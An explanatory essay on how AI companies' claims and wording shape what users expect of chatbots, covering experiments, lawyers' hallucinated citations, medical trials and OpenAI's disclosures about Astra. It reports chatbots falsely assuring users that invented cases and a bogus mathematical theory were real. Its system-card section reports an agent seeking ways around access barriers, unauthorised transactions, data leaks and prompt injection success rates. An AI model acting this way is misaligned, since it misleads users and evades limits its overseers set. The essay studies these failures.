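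A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible beforehand. When Hou and colleagues repeated the calculation for language models, assuming that any effect would typically be half as large, only two of the 13 outcomes still had a Bayes factor of at least 3. The experiment is decent evidence against a moderate effect of wording and weak evidence against a small one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could still matter if people encounter such language every day for years.

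The articles about danger did change some views. Ratings of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. Confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 37. Most other outcomes were inconclusive, but the evidence favoured no change on three, including who is to blame for harm and whether AI will replace workers.

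The articles are by far the most likely cause of the fall. This part of the study had no control group of its own, and the questions about safety testing differed before and after reading, so the second set might have led to gloomier answers regardless of the articles. But the other four groups answered the same two sets, and their confidence in testing went up, and their ratings of AI's effect on society went up slightly.

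### OpenAI's claim inside the experiment

Both versions of the language-model articles included a company's claim about what its model could do. In both versions of the last article, adapted from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model, OpenAI compared the model's results on hard science tests to those of PhD students. The reading test asked about this comparison, so most participants probably noticed it.

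The claim about PhD students doesn't seem to have persuaded readers that AI would soon rival professionals. Of those in the human-like group who gave an opinion, 39% thought, both before and after reading, that AI would manage medical treatment at least as well as human doctors in 10 to 20 years. In the plain group, the share fell from 40% to 35%. It changed by similar amounts among people who read about recommendation systems and so never saw the claim, falling by six points in one group and two in the other.

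In Hou and colleagues' study, people read OpenAI's comparison of o1 with highly educated humans, and their broader expectations hardly changed. This is only a rough test of whether companies' claims change beliefs, and the study was not designed as one. A reader could accept that o1 did as well as PhD students in physics and still prefer a human doctor's judgement. OpenAI's wording in 2024 was also far more careful than "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything".

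### Why the two results are compatible

The two experiments had different results, but they also tested different things. Morabito and colleagues gave people different information about how capable a model was and found that this changed their impressions of it. Someone who reads that a model scores 4 out of 4 for reasoning has a reason to expect more of it than someone who reads that it scores 1. Hou and colleagues kept the information the same, changed the verbs, and found that people's impressions did not change. Saying that a model "thinks" about a problem rather than "processes" it tells readers almost nothing extra about how often it gets the answer right.

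Taking human-like words out of an article may also do little to change what readers believe about AI. In CNTI's interviews, people used words such as "thinking" for chatbots because they had no others. If readers translate "processes" back into "thinks", the two wordings will have much the same effect.

The outcomes also differ. The participants who rated intelligence were rating one chatbot they were about to use. Those who read the edited articles gave opinions about doctors, teachers and society. They had probably held these opinions for some time, and such opinions have many other sources. Nobody asked them how intelligent or accurate a language model is today. Human-like verbs might well raise readers' estimates of a model's intelligence or accuracy a little, and a specification sheet for GPT-5 might not change anyone's view of AI's effect on society.

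Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, and the effect of the danger articles fits this. If they are right, critics should worry less about the words "reasoning" and "hallucination" and more about claims about what people can expect to get, such as "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you". "AGI" is harder to classify because readers who take it to mean a machine as capable as a person will see a large claim about capability, while readers with no definition in mind may see only an impressive word.

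### Experiments with AI that wasn't there

Earlier researchers studied how describing an AI affects people when there is no AI. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients may feel better after taking a sugar pill because they expect to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI system would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, in one version by watching them through their webcam, but nothing adjusted the puzzles. In experiments with 369 and 100 people, those who believed they had AI support expected to do better and still thought afterwards that it had helped, although their error rates did not change significantly.

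It is hard to talk people out of this belief. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told some participants that their AI system had worsened people's performance and raised their stress, and called it "unreliable" and "risky". Others read that it was reliable and improved performance. The task was to recognise letters flashed on a screen, and there was again no AI. Both groups expected to do better with the system switched on. The laboratory study had usable data from only 64 participants, but an online study with 95 people found the same result.

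This seems to conflict with the finding that an understated description lowered people's expectations of a chatbot. The two studies used different comparisons, which may explain the difference. Participants in the chatbot study read that their model was worse than other AI models, which is easy to believe. Kloft and colleagues asked people to believe that AI help is worse than no help, and their participants apparently did not. Such people already have a general confidence in AI, and a company can benefit from it without saying anything false, as the Carlton advertisement benefited from what smokers already believed about tar.

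*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) found the same jump in expectations but no lasting effect. Some companies sell "AI-assisted" computer mice whose only AI is a button that opens a chatbot. The researchers gave 28 students an ordinary mouse and told them, for parts of the session, that AI was correcting their movements or reading signals from their body. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but they were no faster or more accurate with it, and afterwards they found the mouse no easier to use and the task no less demanding.

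The sample was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small lasting one. The students may also have lost their illusions quickly because a mouse is familiar and the cursor shows at once whether a movement was accurate. People who get help with word puzzles don't have a similar sense of how hard the puzzles would have been without it. Much of what people ask chatbots is more like the puzzles, because they can't easily tell how good an answer is.

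The best-known early experiment on chatbots concerned beliefs about their motives rather than their ability (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). Its 310 participants each read that a mental health support chatbot had no motives, cared about them, or would try to deceive them, then spent about half an hour with it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told it cared believed the description, compared with 44% of those told it would try to deceive them. Those told it cared rated its advice higher.

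The effects were stronger for a chatbot built on GPT-3 than for one based on ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. A flattering description seems to influence people more when the system partly matches it. If so, the same exaggeration could mislead more people in 2026 than it would have in 2020, because products are now good enough to make it believable. The conversations also tended to confirm what people had read. Those who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too.

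### Labels for cars and other products

A label can work differently from a description because it is short and people supply most of its meaning. For example, von Felten and colleagues cite experiments by Langer and colleagues in which people thought a system was more complex and more competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called something like "computer". In some uses, though, the "AI" label made people trust the system less.

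The label "AI" can also make people trust a system's output less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey of 3,861 people in which readers thought a news article was less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated. The label did not change their support for the policy the article described. The public apparently thinks of AI as clever but also as a source of doubtful text, and which of these a label brings to mind depends on where it appears.

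Driver assistance is a natural comparison to chatbots, because a system's name, such as Tesla's "Autopilot", may suggest to drivers that they can stop doing something. Dorsch and Deroy published an experiment in 2025 on describing AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable". Hou and colleagues count it among the studies in which such language did not affect people's judgements overall. But both words are praise, and neither describes what the car will do. A name that implies the car can steer itself is much more like "an expert in anything", since both suggest that the person can pay less attention.

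A change in belief also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Leffrang and Mueller, whose work von Felten and colleagues describe, labelled an ordinary statistical model as "AI". The label changed people's perceptions of the model but didn't make them any more or less likely to take its advice.

### The untested case: "AGI" over months

No known experiment tests how the term "AGI" affects ordinary users' beliefs, even in the short term. Experiments on related terms are a poor substitute. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that people often confuse AGI with "human-level AI", "strong AI" and "superintelligence", so two readers of the same headline may form quite different expectations, and averaging their answers could hide both. He also describes the view that companies use the term to set their new products apart from the rest of AI. It should be easy to test whether the term has that effect. Researchers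 could introduce the same chatbot to some people as an AI assistant and to others as an early form of AGI, then compare the error rates the two groups expect.

Months of exposure to the companies' claims are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Experience made people's ratings more accurate within one session, which suggests that regular users would eventually stop believing most of what they heard at a launch event. But the companies release new models every few months and make new claims for each. A user who has learned where the old model fails can't be sure that the new one fails in the same places, and the company is telling her that it doesn't.

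Researchers can now find few people who have heard nothing about AI. Any experiment will therefore measure the effect of one more claim on people who have already heard hundreds, and that effect could be close to zero even if the earlier claims did a lot to shape their beliefs. Following the same people through a launch would avoid part of this problem. If researchers had asked the same few thousand users every month in 2026 how often they expected ChatGPT to be wrong, they could have seen whether the estimates fell in September, when Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era, and whether they had risen again by November.

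## What happens when users expect too much or too little?

A wrong idea of how often ChatGPT makes mistakes causes harm only when somebody acts on it. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her lease allows a dog. She decides whether to ask a chatbot, how carefully to check its answer against the lease, and then whether to get the dog. If she expects too much of the chatbot, she will probably check too little. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or needed checking. If she expects too little, she may never ask, or may ignore a correct answer. Underuse means underestimating a system and so not using it for something it would do well.

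Companies' claims are only one possible cause of overreliance. A fluent answer can convince people regardless of who made the system, and users may not check an answer because they are in a hurry or don't know enough to check it. These causes often work together, but some evidence can distinguish them. People who trust a chatbot only because of a company's claim should stop once they learn that the claim is false. If hurry is the cause, people who know that chatbots invent things will still accept false answers. If fluency is enough, people will trust systems that nobody has advertised to them.

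### What two lawyers believed

Courts make lawyers explain their mistakes, sometimes under oath, so legal cases are a good record of what users were thinking. In the most famous case, Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca, his lawyers filed a brief in March 2023 that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had practised for 30 years. His declaration to the court, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, says he understood that ChatGPT "worked essentially like a highly sophisticated search engine". He had never used it for work before, and knew of it from his college-aged children and from articles about what AI might do for law and business. He turned to it because he couldn't search federal cases with his firm's usual research program.

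At the hearing, Schwartz called ChatGPT "like, a super search engine" (Weiser and Schweber, 2023, *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*). Many of the Americans in the Searchlight survey made much the same mistake. A search engine may find the wrong case but doesn't invent one, so Schwartz wasn't watching for invented cases. If anything, he took ChatGPT for a simpler and more familiar kind of program than it was, so his belief had little to do with near-human intelligence.

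ChatGPT's answers strengthened the belief. When Schwartz asked for the full decisions, it produced excerpts with judges' names, detailed facts and citations. In *Affidavit*, Schwartz (2023) swore that it had also "assured the reliability" of its content. Even after the judge had questioned the cases and Schwartz himself suspected they were fake, ChatGPT told him that the main one, *Varghese*, "does indeed exist".

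But fluency only partly explains what Schwartz did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese*, failed to find it, and relied on it in court anyway. "Maybe it's unpublished," Schwartz remembered thinking. *Varghese* was also badly written, opening with a claim over one man's death and then turning into the story of another man who missed a flight because of overbooking. A specialist would probably have stopped there, but Schwartz's side said he was "completely unfamiliar" with the bankruptcy issue he was researching. His colleague Peter LoDuca also relied too heavily, but on Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years and trusted enough to sign the brief without reading any of the cases.

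Schwartz gave this account while facing sanctions, and Castel found that he had acted in bad faith, so it deserves some caution. Still, blaming a company's promises would have been an obvious excuse, and he didn't use it in these statements.

A more recent case is closer to the inflated expectations that critics worry about. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a murder appeal brief that contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other material, presuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He said he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate, and one justice asked him whether he watched the news.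 Reuters did not report where he got the idea that the summary would be bulletproof.

### 2,334 cases, and fewer each quarter

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has kept a database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, a pace that would bring the full quarter to roughly 200, though courts may yet rule on more filings from those months. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

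Better models are a plausible explanation, but they may also be making errors harder to see. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that nobody notices. Checking whether a real case contains a quotation takes longer than checking whether a case exists. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law.

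Most of the people in the US cases were representing themselves without a lawyer, according to Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford (quoted in Willison, 2025). She points out that many Americans cannot afford a lawyer. For them the alternative to an AI-written brief may be a worse brief or none, so using a chatbot doesn't show that they thought it was an expert. They are also the least able to check what it gives them.

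Other cases look much more like haste. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had already learned that a citation in one of his filings was false. He promised it wouldn't happen again and then, as a justice noted, cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence" (reported in Scientific American). Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two but spared the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The penalties can be much larger. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations ended the case and cost him nearly $39,000.

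Knowing that chatbots make things up doesn't reliably stop people from using AI output unchecked. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a journalist covering AI, who presumably knew of the problem, but lost his job for publishing quotations an AI had made up in a story about a rogue AI agent. Checking also takes time, sometimes as much as the tool saved, and workers under pressure to produce more have a reason to skip it. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers which found that they left AI output unchecked mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

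### A discovery that wasn't one

Some users have come away from conversations with chatbots believing they had made a scientific breakthrough. The New York Times documented one such case in August 2025, using the user's own transcripts. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks that May talking to ChatGPT. It told him that his ideas about numbers amounted to a new kind of mathematics with enormous practical consequences. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

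Brooks checked repeatedly, but mostly by asking the system that had made the mistake, as Schwartz had when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The newspaper attributed the episode mainly to flattering answers in an extremely long conversation, rather than to anything OpenAI had advertised. Company claims could still have contributed indirectly, by making it seem reasonable that a chatbot would recognise new mathematics. That idea is no longer foolish, given the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026. But mathematicians and computers can check those proofs outside the conversation, and a user with a supposed discovery needs the same kind of check.

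### Consultants who would have done better alone

These cases show that overreliance happens but not how often, because nobody counts the users who checked the output. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic work, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it finished about 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced clearly better work.

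The researchers also designed a task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they read the interview notes closely. About 84% of those working without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4.

Lack of expertise doesn't explain that gap well, since most consultants could do the task unaided. The gap also didn't depend on an executive telling them that GPT-4 was an expert, though it was already famous and some may have believed it was. A current model would very probably solve this problem, and people would then do better with it than without. But a newer model doesn't remove the difficulty the consultants had in recognising that one task was unlike the other 18.

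### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In medicine, the largest controlled trial of this kind found a different failure. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to help them, while the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home.

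| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. A company could truthfully have advertised the first row of the table, but buyers would have learned almost nothing from it about the second.

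Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. The models then mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, and even when they did, users often left it out of their final answers. Users couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the users' own lists were barely better at 38.7%. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

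All three models are now old, and better ones should make fewer mistakes of the last kind. Whether they also help people describe their symptoms depends on how they conduct the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot. Four versions drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis, and they were on average about 28% more accurate than the fifth, which let users lead. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, though they couldn't ask questions of their own. The user-led version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not new either, so the improvement came from changing the interview. But the study scored only the chatbot's diagnoses, not what people did next, and much of the loss in Bean's trial came at that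 stage.

Tests of newer models without real users have given mixed results. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes but advised seeing somebody within a day or two for a dangerous complication of diabetes. The 52% figure is weaker than it sounds because, as the reply *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out, it comes from only four written cases, covering asthma and that diabetic complication, each repeated in 16 variants. The reply also reports results from running the original cases on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models, and argues that part of the measured failure comes from the way answers were requested.

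Newer models can also be less safe than older ones. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 OpenAI models ten times on each of 45 cases. The most accurate was o1-mini, at 74%. The two versions of GPT-5 missed emergencies in two and three of 20 trials, while every other model recognised both emergencies every time. The models were worst at telling people when they could safely stay at home. The best model did so 48% of the time, so following the models' advice would send many people to a doctor unnecessarily.

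No trial appears to have repeated Bean's experiment with a model from late 2026. Current models probably know enough medicine to do better than GPT-4o did, but there is still no evidence that the people using them would also make better decisions.

### Good advice that people reject

Charlotin can count invented citations because judges write about them. Nobody keeps a database of correct answers that people ignored or questions they never asked, so underuse is easy to overlook.

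One experiment measured both errors in the same people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions. CORA, an AI system running on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, then showed them its answer to each, with sources, and they could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

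The doctors were wrong and CORA was right 171 times, and in 61 of these they did not adopt its answer. They were right and CORA was wrong 48 times, and in 17 of these they gave up their own correct answer. They therefore lost more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. By the same counts, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying every answer. They couldn't have known that in advance, and with a less accurate system the result would be reversed. These counts also don't measure how much harm each error would do to a patient.

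The sources made a large difference to both errors. When doctors thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also kept their own correct answer against bad advice in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the sources at random, so some of those wrong answers may simply have been more believable. A stronger model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to catch (CORA scored 93.0% with GPT-5 on a larger set of questions), but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at catching the ones that remained.

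People can also miss out on substantial benefits by not using AI at all. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Bean's participants got no such benefit. The most likely reason for the difference is that medical students know which details matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis. If so, the same chatbot can help one person a lot and another very little, and a single statement of its ability will mislead one of them.

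Most people offered a medical chatbot may not use it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered one to patients at a large Chinese hospital, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered it used it before seeing the doctor. The chatbot usually warned against medicines and nearly always recommended tests. Using it cut the chance of a prescription by an estimated 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16, so users evidently acted on its advice when they saw the doctor. Patients with access also reported being less satisfied and less willing to follow the doctor's advice.

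It is hard to say what the other 83% missed. Doctors at the hospital prescribed something at 87% of visits, and some of those prescriptions, particularly for antibiotics, were probably unnecessary. But Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out that patients went without medicines they needed, and they declined to judge whether the net effect was good. Returning patients were less likely than new ones to use the chatbot, perhaps because they already knew what was wrong with them, in which case they weren't underusing it.

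### How much can we blame on the companies?

None of the people in these cases is on record as having trusted a chatbot because a company called it an expert or said that AGI was near. Schwartz comes closest. He had read articles about the benefits of AI, and concluded from them that ChatGPT was a search engine. This is only weak evidence against the companies' critics, because people seldom remember where an impression came from, and a lawyer would not help his case by telling a judge that he had believed an advertisement.

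The evidence that overreliance has other causes is stronger. CORA was a research system with no launch event, and doctors still replaced correct answers with its wrong ones. The Alabama lawyer repeated his mistake after learning that the citations were false, and the journalist covered AI professionally. More modest claims from OpenAI would probably not have changed any of these outcomes, but they might have changed what Aarons did, since someone who expects a bulletproof summary has no reason to check it against the transcript.

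Companies' claims could also affect which tasks people give to a chatbot in the first place. Someone who hears that a product is an expert in anything may bring it a murder appeal or a chest pain that she would otherwise have taken elsewhere, then rely on its answers because they are fluent and she is short of time. The experiment in which people copied more from an oversold chatbot hints at such an effect, but the task involved funny phrases rather than legal briefs. Almost none of the recorded harm has been traced to company framing, and a substantial share clearly has other causes. For most of the 2,334 court cases, it is unknown whether company claims played a part, because judges usually ask whether a lawyer checked the citations and not why he thought he didn't need to.

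Underuse is even harder to blame on exaggeration, since overselling a product encourages people to try it. Exaggeration may still lead to underuse if the product then fails at something easy, because people who were promised an expert will be more disappointed.

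## What do companies tell users about limitations?

Stephen Aarons, the New Mexico lawyer whose brief contained testimony from nonexistent witnesses, said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. OpenAI had in a sense warned him, since it has for years printed a line about the product's mistakes under ChatGPT's text box. It explains the problem in more detail in help pages, contracts and technical documents that users have to look for.

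### Under the text box

In 2025, four popular chatbots carried these notices:

| Product | Notice |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." |
| Claude | "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." |
| Gemini | "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it" |
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated, for reference only" |

All four warnings are fair, and a single line has little room for more. But a user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to consider both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. She usually has a good idea of the harm, but the notice doesn't help her judge the likelihood, because it is the same for a question about the capital of France as for one about mixing two medicines.

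"Mistakes" is also a mild word for invented court cases, like those ChatGPT gave the lawyer Steven Schwartz in the Avianca suit. The disclaimer under the chat box doesn't distinguish inventions from ordinary errors.

### Help pages and terms of use

Anthropic's help page on incorrect answers warns that Claude may produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact, and tells people not to treat it as a "singular source of truth". A similar page in OpenAI's help centre mentions invented studies and citations. Either page would have told Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who cited cases invented by ChatGPT, what he needed to know, but someone who mistakes a chatbot for a search engine has no particular reason to look for one.

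The terms of use are stricter still. In terms that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic warns in its consumer terms that an answer may seem accurate because it is detailed and still be badly wrong. The excerpts that ChatGPT gave Schwartz, with their judges' names and citations, fit that description. Microsoft went furthest in its October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot, describing the product as for "entertainment purposes only", a phrase that dates from the product's early days in the Bing search engine.

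Companies write these terms mainly to limit their liability, so they have a reason to make the product sound less dependable than it is. A person who took Microsoft's clause literally would never use Copilot for work, which can't be what Microsoft wants. The terms are therefore a poor guide to how reliable a chatbot is, as are advertisements, in which companies have a reason to exaggerate.

The terms are also hard to reconcile with the marketing. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI quotes Harvey, a legal AI company, as saying that Astra approaches legal work as a discerning lawyer would. Strictly, this is compatible with terms under which nobody should substitute the output for a lawyer's advice, since a tool can resemble a lawyer in some respects without replacing one. Harvey's customers are lawyers, who can check the work. But a tenant with a question about her lease is less able to check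 it, and she is more likely to see the comparison than the terms.

### What the leaders advise

Some of the plainest warnings have come from OpenAI's executives. On the company's podcast in June 2025, Sam Altman said he found people's very high degree of trust in ChatGPT interesting, because AI hallucinates and "should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

Two months later Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that he saw it as a second opinion, not as people's primary source of fact. He said OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check ChatGPT's answers until it was provably more reliable than a human expert in every field. That same month, Altman introduced GPT-5 as a "legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because an expert in everything might still be less reliable than the best human in some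 fields. But Altman's description gives users no reason to keep checking answers, which Turley plainly thought they should do.

OpenAI gave users similarly mixed advice at the Astra launch. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese, who expects people to delegate much more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". People who direct work at a higher level normally check less of the detail. That may be sensible if Astra makes far fewer mistakes than its predecessors, so a careful user would want to know how many it makes.

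### Factual error in Astra's documents

A user could look for that number in several places. The table shows what OpenAI said about factual errors, meaning false statements about the world in an answer, in the material it published about Astra in September 2026. It also includes the chat notice and the terms of use, both in the older versions quoted above.

| Where | What it tells a user about factual error |
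|---|---|
| Notice in the chat window | ChatGPT can make mistakes |
| Astra launch post | "Unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work, but no error rate for answers |
| Safety overview | Nothing in its seven main points |
| System card, section on hallucinations | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged |
| Launch post for GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Astra's factuality is "state-of-the-art" |
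| Terms of use | Output should not be anyone's only source of fact |

OpenAI's launch post could easily mislead a reader who searches it for the word "hallucination". In the text, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which suggests that Astra's 4.2% covers only what the model says about itself. But the results table omits the word "capability", so a reader could reasonably conclude that about one answer in 25 is false.

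OpenAI put the main safety findings for Astra on a separate page for people who would not open the full card, using the same wording as the card's opening section. Its seven points cover hacking ability, resistance to misuse, alignment, monitoring, how readable the model's reasoning is, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk conversations. These are serious matters, particularly for a model that can find unknown security flaws by itself, but OpenAI left out factual error, the failure an ordinary user is most likely to meet.

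In a short section of the card, OpenAI describes rerunning conversations in which users had reported errors, this time with Astra. It measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. OpenAI says that Astra did much better than Sol on both measures, and that the improvement was especially large at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. A chart shows the error rates in this test, but the section doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use.

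So even a user who read everything in the table would learn only that fewer of Astra's ordinary answers contain factual errors than before, not what percentage still do.

OpenAI had described an earlier improvement in the same way when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. It said that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*). If the older model made errors in 30 of every 100 responses, the new one would make them in about ten. If the older model made them in five, the new one would make them in between one and two. The 68% figure fits both cases, but users would need to check answers much more often in the first. The figure also did not apply to people on free accounts, whom OpenAI moved to a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at the same time.

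### What only the system card says

In the launch post, OpenAI admits that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and that extra safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But the company chose to present the most flattering of its results on whether Astra respects limits.

In the post, OpenAI says that Astra never tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review, a second model that blocks risky commands, and never went beyond its authorised target in a hacking test. The card includes both results and a third test that the post leaves out, in which the model ran into an ordinary barrier at work, such as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs. This is a big improvement on Sol's 64%, and most of the situations were low-stakes. But a user who reads only the post would get a quite different idea of how the agent behaves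 when it is blocked than one who also reads the card.

OpenAI correctly writes in the card that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. It expanded its account of these limitations on 9 September, six days after the launch.

The card is also more specific than the launch post about what can go wrong when Astra uses a computer. OpenAI tested it on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, chosen to provoke mistakes. Under the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask, 3.0% of runs ended in an outcome OpenAI classed as misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 4.5% for data leaks. The launch post gives only overall rates of 2.4% and 1.8%, from what it calls an internal computer use safety benchmark. The 4.3% figure is probably more useful to someone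 deciding whether to give an agent her credit card, although her instructions are unlikely to be as confusing as those in OpenAI's test.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will follow them. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

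The two documents differ slightly on health questions. The launch post gives Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a test based on how clinicians use AI. The card gives 64.7%, because OpenAI corrected an error in how it had run the tests on 22 September. Only the card includes the other three versions of HealthBench. Astra scored 95.5 on one of them, called Consensus, the same as Sol. On the hardest version it scored 36.6, up from 33.1. The scores measure how well answers meet a list of criteria, not the share of answers that are correct, so 36.6 doesn't mean that Astra gets about two thirds of hard medical questions wrong. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, explaining that long answers can earn points without being more useful. OpenAI reports these results carefully, but a reader would need patience to work out from them whether to trust Astra's advice about a rash.

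The card also includes promotional language. In the change log for 29 September, OpenAI introduces a new product, dots, as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything".

### Rules for the model's own honesty

A chatbot can sometimes tell a user which specific answer is doubtful, which a company's documents can't do. If it says "I'm not sure about this date", the user gets the warning along with the claim it applies to. In published rules, both OpenAI and Anthropic ask their chatbots to give such warnings.

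In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking implies that a model shouldn't hedge everything, since unnecessary doubt makes a right answer less useful. It also implies that a model should sometimes decline to answer, since declining ranks above giving a wrong answer, even a hedged one.

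In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be "calibrated", that is, to admit when it doesn't know something and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also lists being honest about what one did and didn't do as a mark of a good professional.

These statements describe what the companies want, and training may encourage the opposite. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI argued that hallucinations persist partly because most evaluations measure performance in a way that "encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty", as quoted in Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*. Under the usual marking, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

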